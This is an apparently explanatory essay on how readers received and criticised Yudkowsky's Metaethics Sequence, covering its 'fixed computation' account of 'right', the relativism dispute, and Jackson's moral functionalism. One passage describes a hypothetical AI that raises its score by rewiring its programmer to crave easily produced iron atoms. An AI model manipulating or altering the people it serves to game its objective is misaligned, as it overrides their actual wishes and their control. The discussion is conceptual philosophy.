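# Reception and Critiques of Yudkowsky's Metaethics Sequence

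## What did the Metaethics Sequence claim, and why did readers find it confusing?

The Metaethics Sequence is a series of blog posts about what moral words mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher known for his work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, wrote it in the summer of 2008 for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts are now on LessWrong, the discussion forum that grew out of that blog. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true and what would make them true. This is separate from the question of which acts are right. Two people can agree that lying is wrong and still disagree about whether "lying is wrong" states a fact, expresses a feeling or reports a custom.

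Yudkowsky took up metaethics partly because he hoped to build what he called a Friendly AI, a powerful system that would do what is right, and he thought its builders would need to know what "right" refers to. He also wanted to reassure readers who feared that a scientific account of the mind would leave morality with nothing to be about. His central statement is *The Meaning of Right*, posted on 29 July 2008 as the culmination of a long series of posts. He opened it by disclaiming responsibility for any confusion among people who started there.

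### The theory of July 2008

Yudkowsky first explains how a mind applies the label "should" and leaves the question of what deserves the label for later. His example is a child strapped to railway tracks. If the child should live, then someone should flip the switch that stops the train, and therefore should pull the string that flips the switch and press the button that pulls the string. "Should" spreads backward from effects to causes, while "could" spreads forward from the actions within reach. The planner has a plan when the two meet. A very simple machine could work this way by passing an internal flag for "leads to the child living" back along the chain until it reaches an action the machine can perform.

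Such a machine never wonders why the child should live. People do, and their reasons eventually end in a terminal value, something they value for itself. Yudkowsky points out that they keep arguing even then. Captors once placed no value on the lives of their slaves, and many people now regard that as a mistake, not merely a different taste. A list of what people currently value would not allow for this kind of correction.

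Yudkowsky proposes that for the simple machine, "should" stands for "leads to the child living". For a human being, it stands for a huge computation rather than a list. The computation takes in a situation and checks whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's values if the person heard them. Present values therefore only approximate the ones a person would hold after hearing everything, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". Nobody can write the computation out, because it is too big and people have no more access to it than to a list of their own neurons, although they use it all day.

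Yudkowsky uses an analogy from arithmetic to explain why the output of such a computation can be called true. Suppose people could see at a glance what remainder any group of objects leaves when divided by five, without knowing how they did it. Seventeen apples would look "two-ish" to them. The apples have no physical tag marking them as two-ish, but the remainder is still 2, and anyone who said 3 would be wrong. He thinks rightness is the same kind of property, one that is absent from fundamental physics but that things can still have or lack.

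The next step in Yudkowsky's argument caused the most trouble. He notes that "sexy" can work as a function with two inputs, an admirer and a person admired, so that the answer varies with the admirer. It can also work as a function with one input, the person admired, with a particular standard built in. He holds that "right" has one input. Suppose someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people. If "right" took the judge as an input, killing would become right for him once he had swallowed it. On his account killing would still be wrong, because "right" as he uses it names a fixed computation that takes into account, among other things, whether anyone got killed. The pill would change his brain but not that computation. He might go on to kill, but something other than morality would then be controlling what he did.

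This also gives Yudkowsky a reply to the philosopher G. E. Moore, whose "open question" argument holds that for any proposed definition of "good", one can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. Yudkowsky answers that asking "why is happiness good?" is like asking "why does 4 equal 4?", because happiness is already among the things "good" stands for. In his view, the question feels open only because nobody can see everything the word stands for.

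Yudkowsky concedes that no argument will convince every possible mind. His standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined powerful agent whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips and which moral argument would not persuade. He sees good reason to hope that values overlap among humans with intact brains, since they share an evolved psychology. He added this passage only after the first comments had come in. He expects his account to change nothing in everyday life, where people will keep their morals and argue about them as before.

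### Two calculators and a species that sorts pebbles

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to summarize the theory in a sentence, and Yudkowsky thought Ord had misunderstood it. Yudkowsky wrote in *Morality as Fixed Computation* on 8 August 2008 that he had better try explaining it again, since "Toby's a pro."

This time he started from a failed design for an AI. Suppose a programmer tries to give a machine the principle "do what I want", but the machine ends up scoring outcomes by how much the programmer desires the things that exist in them. Twenty units of something the programmer weakly desires score 20, and thirty units of something the programmer strongly desires score 60, twice as much per unit. The machine can then raise its score by altering the programmer to crave something stable and easy to produce, such as iron atoms, and producing them in bulk. People do not judge futures this way.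 Hardly anyone who heard of the scheme would ask to have their desires replaced with ones that are easier to satisfy.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first computes the answer to "what is 2 + 3?" and is right only if it returns 5. The second computes the answer to "what does this calculator output when someone presses 2 + 3?", so whatever it returns, whether 5 or 54, is correct. He argues that morality is like the first calculator. A person who wonders what to do is asking what will keep friends from harm and how everyone can have more fun, along with about a thousand other things. If the question were instead "What will I decide?", any decision would be a correct answer, as with the second calculator.

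Yudkowsky calls rightness a "fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework". The hedge matters because moral arguments can change a person's terminal values, and even what the person counts as a moral argument. Only the starting point for these changes stays fixed. A reader could reasonably ask how much that leaves fixed. In the comments, Ord asked whether someone whose preferences shift has changed the meaning of "should" or was mistaken either before or after the shift.

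Two days later Yudkowsky tried a story, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. Its Pebblesorters care only about making correct heaps of pebbles, but cannot say what makes a heap correct. An ancient leader declared heaps of 91 correct, and later generations rejected them. Two nations fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Heap Relativists say correctness is just a matter of fashion, but most Pebblesorters are sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out, without being told, that a heap of 8 is wrong.

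The reader is supposed to notice that a heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime. Heaps of 91 and 1957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 times 13 and 1957 is 19 times 103. So the Pebblesorters have a definite question, they can be mistaken about its answer, and arguing brings them closer to it. But nothing about intelligence would make a machine care whether a heap is prime. Humans arguing about justice are meant to be in the same position, though their question is far more complicated than whether a number is prime.

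Readers understood the parable in different ways. "I get it now. Brilliant," wrote one. Another said that the story, unlike the earlier posts, had made clear why nobody should trust a clever machine to discover morality unaided. A third took it to imply that the relativists were right. At least one reader didn't notice the primes until another commenter mentioned them.

### How the confusion showed itself

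Readers were confused from the first reply to *The Meaning of Right*. Hanson commented that intellectuals owe their readers a few sentences stating their core claims, and he asked for some. He also asked what the arguments that would "sway" us, which are part of the computation, would sway us to do. If they sway us to act, he argued, then morality is what we would want after thinking everything through, but if they sway us only to agree that an act is moral, we still need to know what we are agreeing to. Yudkowsky answered the request for a summary by saying that he preferred to write first and summarize afterward. Another reader seconded Hanson, and several had trouble understanding the function with one input.

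By 19 August Yudkowsky had concluded that readers were not understanding him. In *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, he admitted that the "inferential distance", the number of steps of background that separate a speaker from a listener, was larger than he had expected. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* traces people's habit of underestimating this distance to life in small hunter-gatherer bands, where everybody knew much the same things. Yudkowsky had called morality a "computation" and then explained that word as "abstracted idealized dynamic", but neither term got across the distinction between doing the right thing, doing the human thing and doing one's own thing.

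Yudkowsky suspected that his training in logic had made the distinction look easy. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Adding the principle that whatever PA proves is true gives a slightly stronger system that seems just as trustworthy, because the principle covers PA's proofs and not the new system's own. A system whose principle covers its own proofs is different. Löb's theorem says that if a system of this kind can prove "if T is provable here, then T is true", it can already prove T. A system that includes this principle for every statement therefore proves every statement, including the false ones. PA corresponds to the first calculator, and the system with a principle about its own proofs corresponds to the second. PA with the added principle corresponds to a calculator that works out what the first one would answer, and so also returns 5. Yudkowsky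 wanted "right" understood as a particular framework of justification, like PA, and not as a licence to believe or do whatever one happens to believe or prefer.

Mixing up these levels probably does not explain most of the resistance. A participant in a later discussion replied that the blog's more sophisticated readers could keep the levels apart and were still dissatisfied. But some readers did misread Yudkowsky. Under the August post, several people debated whether everyone's values would converge on a single ideal, which they took to be his claim, until he told them he had never said so.

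The question came up again in January 2011, when Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong writer who described metaethics as his specialty, told the forum that he could not work out Yudkowsky's position and asked for help. He added that Hanson and Ord had not managed it either. A comment by the philosopher Richard Chappell cleared things up for him, at least for a time. Other participants saw no great difficulty. One remarked that Yudkowsky thinks the way you would expect an intelligent programmer to, and that the hard part was translating him for philosophers. But the confident readers disagreed about what the theory said. One summed it up as an instruction to maximize your preferences, whatever they are. Another said that preferences are not the source of morality and that caring about them is just one part of it. The second reading fits the pill and calculator examples much better.

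In October 2013 Chris Hallquist posted *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* to the forum, where it drew 231 comments. A commenter called Error said they hadn't found the posts all that confusing but were unsure whether to agree with them. Someone set up a poll asking whether people had understood the sequence when they read it. The result surprised Hallquist, who wondered whether the complaints had come from a "loud minority".

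He may have been right. Everyone in these threads chose to be there, and a title like Hallquist's attracts people with a grievance, so we can't estimate from the comments what share of readers were confused. The poll drew on the same crowd and relied on people's own sense of whether they had understood. The commenter Shmi asked how anyone would know, since there was no set of problems to test it. The conflicting summaries of 2011 suggest this worry was serious. The threads do show that trained and sympathetic readers failed to extract the thesis, that they could often point to the passage that stopped them, and that Yudkowsky agreed he had not got it across.

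### Explanations of the confusion

In 2011 Muehlhauser blamed Yudkowsky's vocabulary, which he complained took hundreds of posts to learn. He wished Yudkowsky would state his positions on the standard debates, such as cognitivism, the view that moral sentences can be true or false. In Hallquist's thread he suggested that knowing the professional terms might have made the posts harder for him to follow. The text gives plenty of support for his complaint. Yudkowsky calls moral judgments "subjunctively objective" and "subjectively objective", and explains the word "right" using pointers and functions. In 2008 a reader who knew functional programming had to explain to the others that a one-input function can be a two-input function with the first input already filled in, and observed that not everyone has studied Lisp. But this reader still concluded that the one-input function was simply "one's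 subjective morality", an impression Yudkowsky did not want to leave. Translation did not settle everything for Muehlhauser either. Nearly three years after Chappell's comment, he wrote that he was still confused, now because he could find no argument that human values would converge.

A commenter called komponisto thought the sequence was mislabeled as metaethics. In komponisto's view, Yudkowsky defends an ethical theory, that morality for humans is what humans would value under idealization (after learning the facts and hearing the arguments that would move them). He never defends the general metaethical claim behind it, that morality for any kind of being is what that kind of being would value under idealization. This is partly fair, since *The Meaning of Right* does put particular goods such as happiness and survival into the meaning of "right", where a philosopher would expect a neutral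 account of the word. It also starts from one speaker's usage and doesn't argue for a rule that covers all speakers. But the post also gives an account of what moral claims refer to and how they can be true, which is metaethics by any ordinary definition, and it offers no new verdicts about which acts are right. When pressed, komponisto conceded that the complaint was largely about terminology.

In the thread's most popular answer, Ishaan thought readers were confused by two claims in the 2008 posts that seem incompatible: that morality is not arbitrary, and that no argument compels every mind. Ishaan reconciles them by separating two senses of "good". In the first, "good" means what humanity as a whole would value under idealization, so a paperclip maximizer does not think paperclips are good and has no interest in what is good. In the second, "good" means whatever a given agent thinks everyone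 ought to promote, so the maximizer does think paperclips are good. Yudkowsky uses the first sense and many of his readers use the second, so Ishaan considers the disagreement purely verbal.

This accounts for a lot, including why one reader came away from the Pebblesorters believing that the relativists had won. It fits the text less well where it defines "good" by reference to humanity, since "do the human thing" was one of the readings Yudkowsky had been trying to rule out. Another commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, noted that the definition suggests different things would be good if human values were different, which Yudkowsky wants to deny. When someone asked whether the idealized values were those of each individual or of humanity, Ishaan replied that Yudkowsky himself had been ambiguous. *The Meaning of Right* is ambiguous on this point. Yudkowsky explains what he means by "right", then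 assures the reader that the same computation labels things right in the reader's own brain. One 2008 commenter immediately objected that another person's word refers to that person's computation, "which may or may not be the same as yours".

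## Is the theory a form of relativism?

Readers who were confident they understood the theory still disagreed about whether it was a form of moral relativism. Moral relativism is the view that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a standard, such as a person's or a culture's, and that no standard is correct for everyone. Allan Crossman called the theory relativist in August 2008, in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Yudkowsky had written in the post that everyone except relativists knows the moral question is not just "How can I do whatever I want?" Crossman replied that this rules out egoism but not relativism. He agreed that it is an objective fact whether an act is good by the standards of the "blob of a computation" that a given person cares about. But he saw no way to show that one blob is more correct than another, except by the blobs' own standards. He did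 not mean this as an attack, since he thought some very ethical people had been relativists.

Roko, another commenter, agreed and said the technical name for the position was moral anti-realism. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion of them. A commenter called Larry defended Yudkowsky. Larry thought a relativist would find it meaningless to pass moral judgment on something as alien as a paperclip maximizer, whereas Larry was willing to call it an abomination. Larry summed up the view by saying that morality is real but arose on this planet in one species, and that it is nearly universal among humans, which is good enough.

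Yudkowsky denied the charge later that month, writing that he was not a relativist, "not even in the slightest". He argued that humans are better than the Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives, while the Pebblesorters are "p-better" than humans because they care about heaps. Both species could accept both statements, since "better" and "p-better" mean different things. Roko pointed out that the defence reads equally well with the humans and the Pebblesorters swapped, and said that this symmetry was enough to count as relativism.

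### Dependence and variation

People use "relativism" to ask both whether moral truth depends on minds and whether it varies from one mind or group to another. A commenter called Jack separated these questions in 2013, under Hallquist's post. If "wrong" meant "against the law", moral truth would vary from country to country, even though what a law forbids does not depend on how anyone feels about it. If "wrong" meant "contrary to attitudes that all humans share", moral truth would depend on minds without varying among humans. Jack thought Yudkowsky held something like the second view, but admitted that he tended to read his own view into Yudkowsky's.

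In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger said he thought the theory was no more mysterious than a taste for ice cream. He prefers vanilla to chocolate, and this preference isn't arbitrary, because he really has it, can't will it away, and has it for definite physical reasons. People can therefore make true and false statements about it, but no argument would persuade every possible mind to like vanilla. When another commenter wondered whether Yudkowsky thought morality was the same for all humans, Bensinger changed the comparison and likened morality to enjoying ice cream at all, which nearly everyone does.

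The ice cream comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a thing must be arbitrary if some minds are indifferent to it. The adjustment also shows how a preference could belong to human minds and hardly vary among them. But the comparison fails for the pill that makes a person want to kill. If a pill reversed Bensinger's tastes, chocolate would become the tastier flavour for him, and nobody would say he was wrong about what is tasty. Yudkowsky insists that killing would still be wrong after the pill, so his answer to the question about dependence has to be more complicated than "yes, as with ice cream". Toby Ord spent much of August 2008 trying to find out what that answer was.

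### Ord's questions about Mary

Ord summarised Yudkowsky's theory as the claim that "I should X" means I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary and said that "I should X" means that X answers his long question about keeping people safe and having more fun. Ord wanted to know where this question came from. He proposed that each person P has a question, Q_P, and that when P says "I should X", P means that X answers Q_P. This leaves open what Q_P is.

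Yudkowsky replied that this could be a request for the cause of Q_P, a way to learn what it is, or a justification for an answer to it. He said that evolution and culture caused Q_P to be what it is, that an AI would learn it by examining P's brain, and that P can justify an answer to it only by appealing to Q_P itself. None of this told Ord what Q_P contained, so he invented a simple case. Mary values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments, if she heard them, would lead her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no further argument would then change her mind. Ord asked whether Q_Mary is "What maximizes Mary's pleasure?" or "What maximizes the sum of pleasure?"

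Yudkowsky answered that Q_Mary includes both the selfish question and Mary's responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. He called the result of working out those changes EV_Q_Mary, which may well be the question about everyone's pleasure. Since people ordinarily use "should" in a way that allows for moral argument, he thought Mary's "should" refers to EV_Q_Mary. So selfish Mary is already mistaken about what she should do, and her "should" keeps its meaning when the arguments persuade her. Yudkowsky would say that she has made moral progress within the same "frame of moral reference", as the descendants of the ancient Greeks have. If an AI rewired her brain against her will, he would count that as harm, not progress, just as with the pill.

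This brings Yudkowsky closer to Ord's summary than he seemed to acknowledge. Under both formulas, Mary should promote everyone's pleasure. But under Ord's she is talking about what a better-informed Mary would attempt, while under Yudkowsky's she is talking about pleasure, and her dispositions only determine which question about pleasure she is asking.

The answer also depends heavily on how one works out EV_Q_Mary, about which Yudkowsky had less to say. He conceded that people are not very coherent, so hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead them to different final values. Another commenter replied that he then needed some way to tell approved orders from unapproved ones. Yudkowsky thought people could ignore the problem in ordinary life, where anyone who tells you a relevant truth is helping you. A superintelligent AI could search through an enormous number of argument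 sequences, and for that case he proposed considering all of them and seeing how far the results agree. This is a sensible engineering precaution, but where the results disagree, Mary's "should" seems to have no definite answer, and two people who began with identical values could end up with very different ones without either having made a mistake. It was also unclear what counts as an argument, and one commenter asked whether hitting someone with an iron rod would qualify.

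Ord also raised a case in which Mary would approve of the values she will hold next year, and next year's Mary would approve of those she will hold the year after, but today's Mary would reject those later values. He asked whether two good changes had then added up to a bad one. "That's progress," Yudkowsky replied, adding that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of modern civilization. That may be so, but a series of small changes, each approved in advance, could also make a decent person cruel. Something other than Mary's approval at each step has to distinguish the two cases.

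Yudkowsky recognized that extrapolated values cannot define their own extrapolation. Such a definition either never finishes or allows any result, which is the flaw in the second of his two calculators. The procedure has to start from Q_P, and he accepted that any choice of procedure is a guess that others could challenge on moral grounds. He had therefore told Ord what kind of thing fixes the meaning of "should", but not exactly what fixes it.

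### Chappell's reading

Richard Chappell's 2011 comment, which cleared things up for Muehlhauser, explains the theory using the concept of a rigid designator, from the philosophy of language. A rigid designator is a word that picks out the same thing in every possible situation we describe, whatever first fixed its reference. The usual example is "water", a word people attached to the stuff in their rivers and lakes, which is H2O. If they now describe a world whose rivers contain some other clear liquid, they will say that those rivers contain no water. Although the habits of English speakers explain why "water" refers to H2O, sentences about water are not about those speakers.

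Chappell took Yudkowsky to be treating "right" in the same way. On this reading, the word means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods such as happiness and survival, and it means this because the speaker values them or would value them under idealization. Chappell called this "metasemantic subjectivism", meaning that the speaker's values explain why the word means what it does but are not part of what it means.

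He then imagined a counterpart of himself, KillerRichard, with the terminal values of a serial killer. Each man's words get their reference from his own values, which gives these results:

| Sentence | Spoken by Richard | Spoken by KillerRichard |
|---|---|---|
| "Murder is wrong." | True | False |
| "Murder is right." | False | True |
| "Murder would be wrong even if I had a killer's values." | True | False |
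| "Murder would be right even if I had ordinary values." | False | True |

The third sentence corresponds to the case of the pill. When Richard imagines having a killer's values, he still uses "wrong" with its current meaning, so murder is wrong in the imagined situation too. Tyrrell McAllister repairs Ishaan's definition of "good" in the same way, saying that the word should refer to what humanity's actual values would yield under idealization.

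Chappell thought this an improvement on simple subjectivism, the view that "right" just means "what I want", because it explains why nobody should welcome having their desires replaced with ones that are easier to satisfy. But the table also shows that when Richard says murder is wrong and KillerRichard says it is right, both statements are true. The two are talking past each other, and Chappell did not believe that people do this when they disagree about murder.

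### Three objections and the replies

Chappell complained as early as 2008 that the theory leaves no room for fundamental moral disagreement. For example, Bob might say that abortion is wrong, and Sally that it isn't. If Bob's statement is true whenever his own norms prohibit abortion, and they do, then Sally seems to have nothing left to deny.

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, published on 10 August 2008, Yudkowsky answered that Sally can deny that Bob's norms prohibit abortion, because Bob has no direct access to what his own morality implies. He compares that morality to a computer program with six states and two symbols that writes more than 10^1439 ones before it halts, an output that is not obvious from reading the program. Bob might be wrong about what fetuses can perceive, or he might have settled on a rule about who counts as a person while confused about consciousness. His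 Christian upbringing might still bias his judgment after he has decided to discount it, or he might believe that scripture settles the matter.

Disagreement also requires a common subject. In Yudkowsky's example, Bob and Sally discover that each expects most people to adopt his or her view after learning the facts and hearing the arguments, so they assume they are asking the same question and keep arguing. But if their values differed fundamentally, as a paperclip maximizer's differ from ours, they would be wrong to think they meant the same thing by "right".

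Yudkowsky advises against drawing this conclusion about another human being. He suggests that even a psychopath shares our question if, when fully informed, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that cured the condition. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if his own concern for others turned out to be damaged. Roko objected that only someone who already cares about people would want it. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "damaged", not "missing", and that he wants to stay with the rest of humanity. The commenter Zubon asked whether he would also take a pill to reduce his concern for others if it proved unusually strong. The question is awkward because a wish to stay close to other people seems to be a reason to take both pills.

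Chappell liked this as an account of everyday disputes, but he had asked about a case in which Bob and Sally still differ when there is no doubt about what each one's morality implies. He thinks they still disagree. In 2011 he compared the theory's treatment of "right" to the word "I". Two people do not contradict each other if one says "I am tall" and the other replies "No, I am not tall". They do if one says "I ought to have an abortion" and the other says "No, you ought not", and Chappell thinks this would be so even if both knew every logical consequence of their beliefs. Another participant objected that his summary left out the computation, and with it the room for error. Chappell replied that the computation allows more superficial disagreement, which is an improvement of degree and not of kind.

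He seems right about that. Yudkowsky's reply works for almost any dispute people are likely to have, because people rarely know what their values imply. In the remaining case, he can explain why Bob and Sally seem to disagree, but he has to say that they don't. Philosophers use a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to make a similar objection to other naturalistic theories. Yudkowsky's defence is that an intuition about disagreement is an apparent datum, not an irrefutable premise. Chappell answered that having to deny the intuition counts seriously against the theory even if the intuition isn't irrefutable. This objection will carry little weight with a reader who doesn't share the intuition.

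His next objection was that the theory makes people infallible about their deepest values. If my fundamental values determine what "right" refers to, I can know without investigation that they are right. The usual reply was that people can be wrong about what their own values are. Yudkowsky had similarly told Ord that if P somehow obtained an exact copy of Q_P, P might not find every part of it attractive. This is a real kind of fallibility, so no one can defend a particular moral opinion by saying "those are my values".

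Chappell explained that this reply doesn't meet his objection. His claim was that, on this theory, people could know infallibly that their fundamental values are right, whatever those turn out to be, not that they could know this about a particular value such as honesty. One defender thought this harmless, because it amounts to knowing that one runs some computation or other. That defence has some force. Someone who decides that "metre" will name the length of a certain stick knows without measuring that the stick is a metre long, but has learned nothing about its length. However, people who wonder whether their deepest values are mistaken don't think the question is empty. On this theory it is, because part of a person's values can be mistaken by the standard of the rest, but the whole set, properly idealized, cannot be.

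It is also unclear how much error the idealization would remove. In 2008, Chappell asked about Bob, a hypothetical person so stubborn that only brain surgery could correct his illogical thinking. If Bob's morality is whatever he would accept after hearing the facts and arguments, his irrationality would remain and become part of what "right" means for him. Yudkowsky could avoid this by idealizing Bob's reasoning as well as his information, but he would then have to say what good reasoning is without relying on Bob's own standards.

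Chappell's last objection is fundamental. He thinks preferences should have no part in fixing the reference of "right", and that morality's standards must be common to all fully reasonable agents. A commenter called Carl replied that defining "reasonable" to exclude a brilliant machine that wants only pencils just moves the problem. Chappell said that he wasn't defining the word. He held that there are brute facts about what is reasonable and that everyone relies on some of them. In his view, a mind that expects the future to be unlike the past is unreasonable even if it is perfectly consistent, and the same may be true of a mind that cares only about pencils.

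The main reply in 2011 was that nobody could supply the objectivity Chappell wanted, since minds are the only places in the universe that contain information about morality, and many possible minds contain none. Chappell answered that this was no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to state objective facts but all fail to, because there are none. Chappell thought that saying morality exists "as a computation" was much like saying that the tooth fairy exists "as one's mother", when a child who learns that her mother left the coin has learned that the tooth fairy doesn't exist. His opponent, lessdazed, replied that words often stay in use after losing an old association, as "write" did when people began to type.

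Neither side proves its case. The reply gives a reason to doubt that anything outside minds could fix the reference of "right", but no reason to think that preferences do. Chappell's alternative rests on facts that he says cannot be analysed. If he is wrong about those facts, the choice between Yudkowsky and the error theorist depends on how much of the ordinary idea of morality something must preserve to count as morality.

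### The sense in which the charge holds

When Yudkowsky denied being a moral relativist in 2008, a commenter called Nominull defended him in a reply that Yudkowsky welcomed. Nominull wrote that calling Yudkowsky a moral relativist because a Pebblesorter might care about primes instead of morality is like calling him a primality relativist because a human might care about morality instead of primes. Whether 91 is prime does not depend on whether humans care about primes.

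Another commenter objected that by this standard nobody could be a relativist about anything. Einstein held that the time between two events depends on the observer's frame of reference. If people on Earth defined "time" as time as it passes on Earth, an astronaut who said that one year had passed since launch, when five had passed on Earth, would be wrong, or would be talking about "s-years". Relativity would seem to vanish only because of how the people on Earth chose to use a word, and no frame would have become special.

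The two analogies differ in that observers in different frames are plainly measuring the same sort of thing, whereas "prime" and "right" look like different subjects. Human morality and pebble-sorting have the same role, since the creatures who care about each use it to decide what to do. If "right" stands for whatever fills that role, humans and Pebblesorters give rival answers to one question and the theory is relativist. Yudkowsky instead takes "right" to stand for what humans happen to have in the role, which means the two groups are answering different questions. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he denies that one can detach "should" from every particular standard and still have anything to disagree about.

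Yudkowsky's denial that his theory is relativist is sincere and, in one sense, correct. He does not think that an act becomes right because someone approves of it, or that a claim can be true for one listener and false for another. He also applies the human standard to everyone, including paperclip maximizers that will never care about it. But Crossman's charge was that nothing except the standards themselves makes one standard more correct than another, and Yudkowsky accepts that. In this sense the theory is relativist, but only about what fixes the reference of "right". Whether this relativity separates only humans from Pebblesorters, or also Bob from Sally, depends on how similar human values would be under idealization.

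## How does it compare with Jackson's theory and with Muehlhauser's pluralism?

When Muehlhauser asked the forum for help in January 2011, Yudkowsky replied that the closest view he had found in standard philosophy was "moral functionalism", also known as "analytical descriptivism". The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson defends this view in his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*. He holds that moral words mean whatever descriptive properties fill the roles that our shared moral beliefs give them. Muehlhauser repeated Yudkowsky's remark in *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory* (2011), with the caveat that moral functionalism is "not quite right". The comparison is still useful because Jackson stated as a formula much of what Yudkowsky conveyed through analogies about calculators and pebbles, and other philosophers have had more than twenty years to look for faults in the formula.

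### Jackson's formula

Jackson begins with folk morality, the network of moral beliefs that ordinary people share. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) divide this network into input, internal role and output clauses. Input clauses lead from non-moral descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral words with one another, as in "doing what is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who come to believe they ought to give up meat tend to become vegetarians.

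A toy folk morality might have just one clause of each sort:

1. Killing someone for fun is wrong.
2. No act is both right and wrong.
3. People who believe that an act is right usually have some desire to do it.

Jackson replaces each moral word with a variable. If x₁ stands in for "right" and x₂ for "wrong", the clauses become: killing someone for fun has x₂; no act has both x₁ and x₂; and people who believe that an act has x₁ usually have some desire to do it. These sentences contain no moral words, so we can look for a pair of properties that makes them true. "Happens on a Tuesday" and "happens on some other day" fail, because some murders happen on Tuesdays and hardly anyone wants to do something just because it is Tuesday. "Increases total happiness" and "reduces total happiness" do much better. If that pair fits, to be right is to increase total happiness.

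Being legal and being illegal fit fairly well too, so three clauses are too few to settle the matter. Real folk morality has vastly more, and Jackson needs them to leave one property that fits the place of "right" well enough. Jackson and Pettit give the general formula:

y is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

Here "∃x" means "there is a property x such that", T is the whole of folk morality with variables in place of its n moral words, and xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right". In plain words, an act is right if it has the property that fills the "rightness" place in folk morality.

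People's present moral beliefs are partly inconsistent, so Jackson applies the formula to "mature folk morality", which is what folk morality would become after debate and critical reflection. Jackson and Pettit find support for the theory in how philosophers argue about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics object that utilitarianism would sometimes permit punishing the innocent, that it demands too much, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern an input clause, an internal role clause and an output clause respectively. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer every objection of this kind, they would have won the argument, and nobody could sensibly ask for more.

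### Where Jackson and Yudkowsky differ

Jackson and Yudkowsky answer Moore's open question in much the same way. Jackson points out that someone can doubt the result of a long addition even when it is correct, and he thinks people can likewise doubt a correct but complicated equation between moral and descriptive terms. Hatzimoysis (2002), in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, objects that both sides of an addition are plainly numbers, whereas philosophers dispute whether "right" and a descriptive phrase pick out the same sort of thing at all. The objection applies equally to Yudkowsky's analogy with apples and primes. Neither analogy shows that rightness is a natural property, but they are enough to block Moore's argument that it couldn't be one.

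Jackson and Yudkowsky differ over who determines what moral words refer to. For Jackson, it is the community. Suppose KillerRichard, Chappell's imagined man with a serial killer's values, learned "right" from his neighbours and uses it as they do. On Jackson's theory, "murder is right" is false when he says it. On Chappell's reading of Yudkowsky, it is true, because KillerRichard's own values determine what he means. The two theories are closer if Yudkowsky meant the idealized values of humanity rather than those of each speaker, but he was ambiguous about this.

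Jackson also works from people's beliefs about how moral words apply, while Yudkowsky works from whatever moves them to act. In the 2011 thread, Yudkowsky gave the example of three equally hungry people dividing a pie they had done equal work for. Humans find it compelling that a third each is an equal division, and they call compelling facts of that sort "fairness". Both theories have the same consequence for the Pebblesorters, though. Jackson's clauses mention killing and pain as well as motivation, so a prime number of pebbles cannot fill the place of "right", however strongly it motivates a Pebblesorter.

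Jackson treats idealization as a public process in which people reconcile general principles with their judgments about cases. Yudkowsky treats it as something an AI might calculate, including the effect of arguments nobody has thought of yet. Either way, someone has to say which changes count as improvements. Hatzimoysis argues that "fair" debate and "critical" reflection are evaluative notions, which would leave Jackson with values in a definition meant to be purely descriptive. Yudkowsky faced a version of this problem with Ord's case of Mary.

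Jackson assumes in his book that moral opinion would converge, and he says openly that he hopes and believes it would. Hatzimoysis asks what happens if two communities' moralities mature differently. Each community's mature morality would then determine what its moral words mean, and the communities would talk past each other. Jackson could try to avoid this by counting only the beliefs common to every moral system, but Hatzimoysis suspects these are trivialities, such as "the just person does the morally right thing", that say too little to define anything.

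Jackson and Pettit now accept that several mature moralities might emerge. People would still disagree in substance on many issues, but on others their disagreement would be only verbal. Jackson and Pettit consider this a significant drawback, though they add that on any theory it is an open question whether two speakers mean the same thing by "right". Yudkowsky had similarly written in 2011 that people who use "should" are not all talking about the same facts, which creates an illusion of disagreement. On Jackson's theory these differences in meaning would be between communities, but on Yudkowsky's they could arise even between two members of the same family.

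### Moral Twin Earth

Chappell's complaint about fundamental disagreement closely resembles an argument in the professional literature, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's Moral Twin Earth. They argue against moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are facts of the natural world or are built from them. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) summarizes the argument. A naturalist has to explain how moral words get their reference, and might say that "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's praise and blame. Horgan and Timmons ask us to imagine a society very like ours in which a different property regulates praise and blame. Their main target was Richard Boyd, one of the Cornell realists. Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2023) explains that Boyd took such causal connections to tie moral words to properties that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

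In 2009 they turned the argument on Jackson. Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, retell it with one speaker from each world. Folk morality on Sonya's Earth is based mainly on the consequences of acts, while on Kano's twin world duties carry more weight. Both societies use "obligatory" when deciding what to do and treat it as especially important. Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says it is not. By Jackson's formula, each is talking about the property that fills the role in their own folk morality, so both can be right. Yet many people feel that Sonya and Kano disagree.

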